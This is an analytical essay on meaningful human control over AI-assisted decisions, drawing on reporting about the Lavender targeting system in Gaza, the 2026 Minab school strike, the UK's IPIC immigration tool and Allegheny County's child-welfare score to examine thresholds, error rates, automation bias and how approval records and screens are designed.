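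Lastly, the commander might approve a threshold, so that every vehicle scoring above 80 goes forward as a target. They cannot foresee which vehicles will be targeted or how many. They can foresee only the error rate, if somebody has measured it. More traffic in the valley will produce more targets even if nobody changes the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 may double the number of people at risk, even though it looks like a minor technical adjustment.

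Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that how much one human approval may cover depends on the circumstances. By default, a person should select the target or choose among several that the software suggests. A person may instead approve a target that the machine has selected if people identified and mapped the objective in advance, or if someone confirms that no civilians are present. Supervision with a veto may be enough for defending an occupied base or vehicle. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement after activation, so they reject approval by parameters alone. Wood accepts it, but in Wood's example the weapon is kept away from farms and building sites. The two positions therefore differ most where civilians may turn up after launch.

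### Lavender

The Israeli military's use of Lavender, an AI targeting system, in Gaza shows what can happen when the important approval comes before any individual strike. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the investigation dates these recommendations to the first six weeks after 7 October 2023.

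In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026), a lawyer and a computer scientist, explain how such a system works. Developers start with data on a small number of confirmed militants. The software then compares everyone else in Gaza with them, using phone locations, communications, payments and family relations. It scores each person from 1 to 100 for their resemblance to the known cases, and everyone above a chosen threshold becomes a target. But people can resemble militants without being militants, and Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group, or none.

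According to Ynetnews's summary of the officers' account, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after checks on a random sample suggested it was 90% accurate. Officers could then adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why the system had selected a person. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the unnamed sources, reported that the army had also accepted in advance 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The army used other software to learn when these men had arrived home, and often struck them there at night with their families present.

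If the reported figures are right, the list included about 3,700 people (10% of 37,000) whom the army's own criteria should have excluded. That estimate is subject to sampling error. If the sample had 300 people, for example, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The army also did not necessarily strike everyone on the list.

An officer who checked one name carefully could have spared one of those people, along with their family and neighbours. Whoever approved the list at that threshold accepted all 3,700 expected errors at once. The brief check could prevent few of them, because a man the system had wrongly flagged would still pass it.

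Accepting civilian deaths in advance made the consequences of approving strikes even more serious. At 15 permitted deaths per strike, 100 strikes on junior operatives could kill up to 1,500 bystanders without exceeding the limit. If 10 of the 100 targets were not militants, strikes on those 10 could account for up to 150 of the bystander deaths. An officer approving a single strike would not see these totals.

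The average error rate also hides the effect of moving the threshold. If the scores are informative, people just above the threshold are more likely to be wrongly listed than people with the highest scores. Suppose a commander lowers the threshold and adds 10,000 names, of which 30% are wrong. The error rate for the whole list rises only from 10% to about 14%, but the list now contains another 3,000 people who should not be on it. Anyone deciding whether to lower a threshold should therefore ask for the error rate among the people it would add.

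### The denial and the later evidence

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful, and commanders had to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. Schrader (2024), in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, also reports the military's claim that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target.

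Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the accounts by proposing that people set the parameters that define a Hamas member and the machine uses them to generate the list. This is plausible, because the military was mostly describing its directives and the officers were describing what they did in practice. An army can require an independent examination and still allow only 20 seconds for it. Even if every analyst followed the directives, somebody chose the definition and accepted an error rate, and the military's statement does not identify that person or the rate.

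At least one outside expert has also reconsidered. Early in the war, an analyst writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubted that the army would trust Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings, to produce targets, noting that military lawyers had to sign off every target, even hundreds in a day. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the same analyst concedes that the Lavender reports challenged many earlier assumptions, but adds that nobody can fully check the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

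Later testimony supports the claim that officers could foresee the harm from individual strikes. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Some had calculated how many innocent people a strike on a house was likely to kill, and some had approved bombings. In many cases the target turned out not to be there. The soldiers are anonymous and Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation, so the film adds witnesses but is not fully independent confirmation. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

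In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that officers could approve each strike on its own terms while the strikes together killed on an enormous scale. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The essay is a polemic, and it attributes more to AI than anyone outside the army can verify. But its point about totals does not depend on those claims, because someone has to be responsible for adding up the approvals even if each one is careful.

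### Control spread over a whole process

It can be hard to say who that somebody is. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the debate concentrates too much on the last person to handle a weapon. Armed forces exercise control through a targeting process in which different people set objectives, develop targets, choose weapons, estimate civilian harm, check the law, carry out the mission and assess the results. A pilot who releases a guided bomb on coordinates from a planning team may never see the target. Someone looking only at the pilot would conclude that nobody was in control, even though other people had made informed judgments about the strike hours earlier. In Ekelhof's view, a new autonomous function has to be assessed against this existing division of labour rather than against an imaginary soldier who decides everything alone.

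Ekelhof's argument describes military practice well and explains why adding an approval button at the end may achieve little. It also makes blame easy to pass along. With a system like Lavender, engineers choose the data, an intelligence unit tests a sample, a commander permits the system's use, someone sets the threshold, an analyst confirms a name, and a pilot drops the bomb. Each can truthfully say they relied on the others. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that each may point to their own limited role and the system's unpredictability, leaving a court unable to establish that any of them acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness.

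Amoroso and Tamburrini also object to relying on control at the planning stage, which they call the "wider loop" and associate with the Dutch government. Planners cannot judge targets of opportunity, which appear only after planning is over. If the weapon acts without restraint in a populated area, the planners' earlier judgment may no longer fit the people there.

An organisation can accept Ekelhof's description and still assign responsibility by naming one person for the threshold, another for the list, and another for each strike. Someone senior should also answer for the total, since an analyst who sees one case at a time cannot. This fits the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven if each of those people knows what the system can do and accepts responsibility for their part.

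### The power to refuse

A named approver also needs to be able to refuse, and rank can make that difficult even when the rules allow it. Ynetnews quotes one intelligence officer as saying, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets". The pressure could come from the top. Ben Daniel retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets. The prime minister asked why it was not 5,000, and the general answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. A junior analyst who rejects a name under such pressure is slowing down work that the head of government wants done faster.

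A junior supervisor's refusal should stop the action by default. Anyone who overrules it should have to do so in writing, under their own name. The supervisor also needs to be able to take an objection to a legal adviser or someone else outside the chain of people who answer for the number of targets.

Software can discourage people from refusing its recommendations, even without pressure from a superior. The British Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to recommend people for immigration decisions or enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on training materials that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The materials refer to recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens settled in Britain.

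Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. EIN, a British immigration law network, adds that rejecting one involves both a written explanation and tick boxes. Officials also have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one.

Suppose an official has 60 recommendations to clear in a day, and each rejection takes five minutes to write up. Rejecting six of them adds half an hour of work compared with accepting them. Late in the afternoon, even a conscientious official may decide that a doubtful case is good enough.

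The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that staff can accept or reject them and have no targets for doing either. Even without such targets, a target for the number of cases completed or a large backlog favours whichever answer takes less time. Privacy International quotes lawyers who say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, and that the Home Office uses the tool in decisions about people in immigration detention. Computer Weekly reports that the group filed a 94-page complaint on 18 August 2025, alleging that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

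None of these sources reports how often officials accept a wrong recommendation, so they show that an incentive exists but not how large its effect is. The Home Office could measure the effect by switching the requirement for some teams and comparing their decisions with those of other teams.

Developers can use explanations of rejections to find faults in the tool, but officials should give a short reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation. If accepting it would lead to someone's detention or deportation, they should explain an acceptance more fully than a rejection. Officials under pressure may write stock phrases, so a manager needs to read a sample of the reasons for both acceptances and rejections.

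### What happens when only one option is left

*Don't blame me* tested how people respond when a system narrows their choices. The study recruited 280 people online and kept 274 in the final sample. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone's flight. An alarm signalled a problem such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six, or from only four, two or one because a simulated AI had greyed out the rest as unsafe. They had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the first nine flights, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

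Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those in any other group. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. A designer can therefore remove several bad options without making people feel less responsible, provided a real choice remains. Although participants with one option felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the system's developer significantly more responsible.

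Every participant could technically refuse, but participants did so in less than 2% of the 2,800 decisions. The paper reports 44 refusals in one place, while its breakdown by group adds up to 50. Even the one-option group refused only 22 times out of 700, or about 3%. The researchers suggest that refusing was a pseudo-choice because it could not get the drone out of trouble. The same could be true of a real approval screen. A supervisor who rejects a recommendation needs to know what will happen next, whether that is a safe pause, a different option or a review by a second person.

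The one-option group also made better decisions, and made them faster, which is the result that should most worry advocates of human oversight. Performance improved only when participants no longer had a meaningful choice. This is partly due to the study's design, because the simulated AI was always right in the flights that counted towards accuracy. If the AI had sometimes greyed out the correct action, the same restriction would have forced people into errors. The participants were also not professional supervisors, and no real drone or bystander was at risk.

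### The moral crumple zone

People who had no choice may feel less responsible, but others may still blame them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technical system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. The light on the control panel went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed. Operators misread the situation and made it worse, and they took much of the blame even though they were relying on an instrument that did not measure what they needed to know.

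An approval screen can leave a supervisor accountable for a decision they did not control. If the screen offers only one option and the supervisor clicks it, the log records their name, the time and the word "approved". An investigator who reads only that log will conclude that the supervisor was responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that responsibility may be divided among so many people that nobody answers for a death, while Elish is concerned that it may fall on the person nearest the machine. Both can happen in one organisation if it records who clicked but not who chose the options.

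Some supervisors deserve blame, so investigators have to establish what the supervisor knew and what would have happened if the supervisor had refused. This is much easier if someone recorded both before the action.

### A sample authorisation record

The record below is for the fictional brigade searching for rocket launchers. It covers the choice of threshold, because that decision is the easiest to mistake for a technical setting. Each strike would need its own shorter record. The figures are invented, but a real record should contain measured ones.

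| Entry | Sample wording | Why it belongs in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The software may nominate vehicles that score 80 or more as suspected rocket launchers. This does not authorise any strike. | An officer cannot later treat approval of the threshold as approval of every target above it. |
| Limits | Northern valley only; vehicles only; at most 40 nominations a day. Nobody may change the threshold or the software under this approval. | The approver can work out the largest number of cases the decision may produce. |
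| Foreseeable harm | In a check of 400 nominated vehicles, 32 were not launchers (8%), mostly farm tankers. Over seven days, expect up to 280 nominations and about 22 errors. If reviewers catch half, about 11 will reach the officer who orders strikes. | The approver accepts a number of likely mistakes, not just a percentage. |
| Named approver | Colonel A. Meyer, who has read the test results and answers for the threshold and for the running total of civilian harm. | One person owns the decision and the sum of its effects. |
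| Power to refuse | Any reviewer may reject a nomination. Reviewers give one line of reasons whether they accept or reject. A rejection stands unless Colonel Meyer reverses it in writing. Nobody has a quota for acceptances. | Refusal takes no more work than approval and stops the action by default. |
| Expiry | Seven days after signature. The approval ends sooner if errors in the daily sample exceed 10%, if expected civilian deaths across all strikes reach five, or if large numbers of displaced people enter the valley. | The approval lapses when the facts behind it are out of date, unless someone makes a new decision. |

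## What the supervisor needs to be shown

In the sample record above, 8% of the vehicles the software nominates are not rocket launchers. Colonel Meyer can use that figure to estimate how many mistakes the software makes in a week, but a reviewer looking at one vehicle has to work out whether that vehicle is a mistake. The reviewer needs to see where each item of evidence came from, how old and how certain it is, how often the system errs in similar cases, and whom the decision will affect. The table applies this list to one lorry, with invented details.

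| What to show | Example | What the supervisor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date of each item | Drone video from 06:40 today; informant's report, 11 days old; map of buildings from 2021 | Spot stale evidence, notice when two items share one source, ask for a newer picture |
| Certainty of each item | Tubes on the lorry bed, half hidden by a tarpaulin; nobody has confirmed the informant's report | Separate what someone saw from what a person or program inferred, and check the weakest item first |
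| Error rate in similar cases | Of 50 nominated lorries with covered loads, 14 were not launchers | Decide how much checking this flag needs |
| People the decision will affect | A family in a farmhouse 60 metres away; a clinic on the same road that opens at eight | Wait, choose another weapon, demand stronger evidence or refuse |

Supervisors need the source of each item as well as its date, because two items can look like independent confirmation when both come from the same old survey. They also need to know what a score means. The score may only rank vehicles by how closely they resemble known launchers, so a vehicle that scores 80 does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being a launcher. Designers should label a case "80% certain" only if they have checked that about 80 in every 100 cases with that label turn out to be right.

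The list also applies to civilian decisions. An official reviewing a benefits claim that software has flagged as fraudulent might see a payslip from March, a warning that two people share the claimant's name, the software's error rate for claimants with irregular earnings, and the number of children who would lose support.

### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

The error rate is the item organisations most easily get wrong. Vendors often advertise how often a system is right across everyone it examines, but the supervisor usually sees only the people it flags.

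Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are true cases, such as people committing fraud. It flags 90% of the true cases and 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, about 15%, are correct. The vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, because the system classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 people correctly, but almost all of those are innocent people it did not flag. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate and would find no fraud.

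The 5% figure is just as easy to misread. It is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, whereas the supervisor needs the share of flagged people who are innocent, which is 85%. The missing ingredient is the base rate, the proportion of true cases among everyone screened. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the system flags and *f* the share of other people it flags, then:

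share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* at 1%, *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, the result is about 15%. If *p* rises to 20% and nothing else changes, the result is about 82%. An agency could therefore test the software on people its investigators already suspected, find that four flags in five were right, and then apply it to the whole population, where most flags would be wrong.

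This also affects how to read the 90% accuracy that Israeli officers reported for Lavender. The estimate of 3,700 wrong names assumes that 90% of the people on the list belonged there. If the 90% was instead the system's accuracy across everyone it scored, most of the names on the list could have been wrong.

A supervisor who knows that 15% of flags are correct can treat a flag as a reason to open the file, not as a finding against the person in it. But even an accurate average can mislead in a particular case. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 on Maven, the American military's targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are too old to describe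 today's system, but they show why an analyst looking at a picture taken in fog needs to know how accurate the system is in fog.

Narrower categories have fewer past cases, so their error rates are less certain. With 14 errors in 50 covered lorries, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 42%. The screen should show "14 of 50" as well as "28%", so that the supervisor can see how few cases the percentage is based on.

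### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. About 260 pupils were there that Saturday morning, according to Marta Bo's legal analysis *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026). The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base.

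The school building had once been part of that base. Satellite pictures show a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). More recent pictures show painted walls, play areas and sports fields.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times found that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

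The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, worked out the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) attributes this account to a New York Times report of 11 March on the military's preliminary findings. Bo notes that, on those findings, the school itself was the target of a precision strike, rather than collateral damage from an attack on the base. A more accurate missile would still have hit the school.

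There were several chances to catch the mistake. American doctrine includes target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. The law leaves less discretion, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

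*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike. But reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones. An internet search could also have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

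In July, three anonymous sources told CNN that the software for developing targets did contain alerts about old data. According to The New Arab's summary, they said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". Their account is compatible with the earlier one. The database did not record that the building was a school, but officials could still have learned from the alerts that its information was too old to trust. Better links between databases would fix the missing record but would not make anyone act on an alert.

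### AI's part in the strike, and the official findings

Reports in March 2026 blamed human intelligence work and old databases. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Bo, drawing on the New York Times, also thought that human error was the key factor and that Claude, the AI model that works within Maven, was unlikely to be the main cause.

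It is unclear what role, if any, AI played. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the military used Maven in the wider campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. If such a system moved an old database entry up the list without showing its age, it could compound a mistake that people had made years earlier. No public evidence establishes that this happened in Minab. Bo adds that such systems can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so feeding one outdated data would point to a preventable failure to configure it properly.

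The United States has been slow to give an official account. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In early July, AP (2026) reported that the administration had neither released the findings nor directly accepted blame. Members of Congress demanded their release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By mid-September the investigation was still not public.

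That month, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than proof in a criminal court, but the finding matters to anyone who approves targets because the mission did not accept a faulty record as an excuse for failing to check it.

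The number of deaths is disputed:

- The UN mission counted at least 156, mostly children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).
- The same mission's total of 178 civilians, in AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), also includes 22 people killed in Lamerd, in a strike that the United States denies conducting.
- Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died in Minab.
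- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers.
- The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children.

### Explanations can raise trust without improving judgment

Designers often try to help supervisors by having the system explain its recommendation. In Minab, an explanation that only restated the database entry would have been little use. Recent experiments suggest the problem is general.

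Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Each participant saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The predictions were right in roughly two thirds of the student cases and three quarters of the income cases. One group saw only these, while the others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

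The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but participants followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so people followed the AI more without getting better at telling when it was wrong. The participants were not trained supervisors. GPT-4o is also an old model, although the researchers compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect very different results.

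The difficulty would remain even with a better model. Suppose a supervisor follows 80% of a system's yes-or-no recommendations, right and wrong alike, and an explanation raises that share to 90%. If the system is right in 95 of 100 cases, the supervisor's correct decisions rise from 77 to 86. An organisation that measured average accuracy would count the explanation as a success, even though the supervisor now catches only 10% of the system's errors, down from 20%.

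Other work supports this. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting a decision and measured whether people followed correct suggestions more than incorrect ones. Textual explanations made no significant difference, but showing the AI's confidence significantly improved the results, as did having the AI ask the user questions. An earlier experiment by some of Marusich's team also found that people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain each prediction was.

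Confidence figures probably help because they vary with the case, which gives a supervisor a reason to trust some recommendations more than others, whereas a fluent explanation can make every recommendation look sound. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people followed wrong advice most often when they rated their trust in the system at 9 or 10, and were more likely to reject good advice when their trust was low. These are correlations, but they suggest that designers should not simply try to raise trust. The confidence figures must also be accurate, or they will mislead supervisors as fluent explanations can.

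Explanations sometimes improve decisions, as they did in a mushroom-picking experiment that Marusich and colleagues point to, so the effect may depend on the task. An explanation can also give a supervisor something to check. The participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) looked for sources to verify ChatGPT's answers, and inconsistencies in its explanations affected how far they relied on it. But people notice inconsistency more readily than error, according to research summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), so a supervisor may miss a seven-year-old mistake if the explanation that repeats it is consistent.

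In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the model wrote its explanations from the same kind of facts that participants could already see in the table, so the explanations added an argument but no new evidence. An explanation such as "this is a naval facility because it lies within a naval compound" is much less useful to a supervisor than a link to last week's photograph.

### When supervisors had another source

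The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, using welfare, criminal justice, behavioural health and other records. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the worker needed a manager's approval to skip the investigation.

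The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong, partly because live database queries had returned zeros where the records contained other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

Although workers needed a manager's approval to skip an investigation that the tool marked as mandatory, they investigated only 66% of these cases, and 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families in the underestimated cases, they opened a welfare case for more than half, compared with 15% for other families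 with displayed scores in that range.

The workers used the tool's score but didn't depend on it. After the tool was introduced, they investigated more of the high-risk cases and fewer of those with low or moderate scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of this to the workers' other sources of information. They could hear what the caller said and open the administrative records themselves. Suppose there had been three earlier calls about a family, but the tool counted none and displayed a score of 12. A worker who opened the file would see the three calls and could investigate anyway. The workers also had time to inspect the records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Newer staff who have always worked with a score might do worse.

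The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped workers or misled them. A worker who saw "earlier calls: 0" might have spotted the fault at once, or trusted the summary and never opened the file.

The study was retrospective, so it could not separate the effect of the records from that of experience or time. Many wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the recalculated score is only what the model should have displayed, which may itself be wrong about a child. Workers still investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. Even with these limits, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that people cannot correct algorithms at all.

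It also suggests why repeated review failed in Minab. A call worker could compare the score with a caller's words and the original records, but a target reviewer may have seen only the database entry and the old imagery. If so, a second or tenth reviewer with the same material would have been no better able to find the error. An organisation should therefore give at least one reviewer a source that the system did not use for its recommendation, such as a new photograph, a public map or a phone call to the person concerned.

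### How much to put on the screen

Supervisors should not be shown everything. Allegheny County introduced its score because workers could not make systematic use of hundreds of data items for every call. More text can also slow people down without helping them. The participants who read extremely persuasive explanations were no more accurate than the others and took much longer to answer, even though timing started only once the whole explanation was on the screen.

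A better arrangement is a short first screen with the original evidence one click away. For the lorry, it might read: "Suspected launcher. Video 06:40 today. Building map 2021, not rechecked. 14 of 50 similar flags wrong. Family 60 metres away." Most people can read that in about ten seconds and see that they should check the map and the farmhouse. The summary does not settle whether to approve, so they still need time to open the video or ask for a new picture.

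The designer has to choose what the supervisor sees first, and should favour information that could change the decision. A lorry's chassis number can stay in the file, but the supervisor needs to see the age of the only evidence that a building is military, because the attack depends on that evidence.

A warning on the screen may not be enough, if CNN's sources are right about Minab. When a fact determines whether an action is lawful, the software should block approval once the evidence for it passes a set age, until someone checks it again. But American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and officers who met a block on every entry would soon look for a way around it. The organisation should therefore reserve the block for the few facts that matter most, and clear the backlog of outdated evidence before an operation starts.

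It can then test the display by giving trained supervisors realistic cases at the pace they will face and asking them afterwards how old the key evidence was and who was nearby. If they cannot answer, shortening the text may help. If they still cannot answer when only the essentials remain, they have too many cases.

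## What the machine removes before the supervisor looks

A supervisor can open the original evidence only if the software has kept it. Before showing a recommendation, the software has usually filtered out most of the data and options it started with. These are called discarded evidence, and the supervisor can decide only on what is left. Whoever designs the filter can therefore hold most of the power over a decision, even if the rules give someone else final approval.

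### From raw data to one question

The table follows the brigade searching for rocket launchers through six steps, with invented details.

| Step | What the software does | What the supervisor may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Gathers drone video and phone data from the valley | Anything no sensor records, such as what the driver would say |
| Filtering | Drops duplicates, old reports and clips that seem irrelevant | A clip of the same lorry delivering milk |
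| Scoring | Compares each vehicle with known launchers | The features that count against a match |
| Ranking | Puts the highest scores first | Doubtful cases far down the list |
| Proposing | Offers three lorries to strike | Waiting, watching for longer or not striking |
| Summarising | Turns 40 items into five lines | The one item among the 40 that doesn't fit |

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive walkthrough by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and the research group AI Now Institute, follows a similar process through one attack. The two groups say that the story is fictional and simplified, but that advanced militaries already use the technology it describes, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

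In the story, an army is watching a town in a neighbouring country. Its software scans satellite pictures for changes and flags twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go, so the army tracks every phone that enters the site. Software intercepts and translates a text message from one of these phones. The analyst on duty can see the original but doesn't speak the regional dialect, and the human translator is unavailable. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency protocol.

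Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. The army's software scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army. It classifies anyone who scores 7 or more as a member, and Christo scored 7. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and confirm or reject the classification.

The evidence includes two Facebook posts that may endorse the opposing army's actions, six phone calls to its members in two weeks, and three trips near one of its bases. About 30% of Christo's Facebook connections belong to that army. The analyst scrolls through machine-translated captions, skips the remaining items and confirms. Commanders approve and send a surveillance drone. Its software classifies four people loading trucks as military-age males based on their size and gait. The analyst then recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

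The analyst formally made the important decisions, but software had picked out the site, worded the message and selected the facts that counted as evidence about Christo. The army first wanted to know what was happening at a community centre, but the software changed the question, and three minutes before the deadline the analyst had to say whether one man was an enemy. The phrase "launching soon" in the message could also describe a youth club. The original message was still on the screen, but it was no use to an analyst who couldn't read it.

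The 30% figure also lacks context. In a town where every third family has a son in the army, most residents might have such connections. An analyst who sees only Christo's figure cannot tell whether it is unusual for the town.

Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, explains in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that in such a process several algorithms feed into one another, each with its own flaws. Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation of an Israeli case in which software confused the Arabic for "payment" with "payload" and people ended up on a target list. Someone noticed that error, but Khlaaf doubts that operators under time pressure will always check.

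Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of six steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all six are right in only about 74% of cases. Real errors are rarely independent, and a later step sometimes corrects an earlier one, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But a supervisor who knows only that the last step is 95% accurate is likely to trust the result too much.

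### Power over the agenda

In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study power only by watching who wins decisions miss half of it, because people also exercise power by keeping matters from coming up for decision. Suppose a factory owner has enough influence over a town council to keep pollution off its agenda. The council may vote freely on everything else, sometimes against the owner, but a researcher who counted only the votes would not see the owner's main victory.

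A log of approvals records that an analyst accepted 90 targets and rejected 10, but not what the software had removed before the analyst arrived. A count of votes likewise omits the options that were kept off the ballot. The power to remove options belongs to the people who decide what the software looks for, which data it uses and how many options it passes on, not to the software, which has no interests of its own.

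Those people can also leave out the option of doing nothing. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) contrasts this omission with British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser says whether the armed forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser says whether they should. Summers imagines a commander, responsible for many coalition deaths, in a compound in a crowded area. A strike might be lawful but still split the coalition or end local people's cooperation with it.

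If the software offers the supervisor three ways to attack that compound, it leaves out the question of whether to attack at all. The supervisor can still refuse all three, but participants in the drone study rarely refused. The software therefore needs to list "do not strike" and "watch for another day" as separate options.

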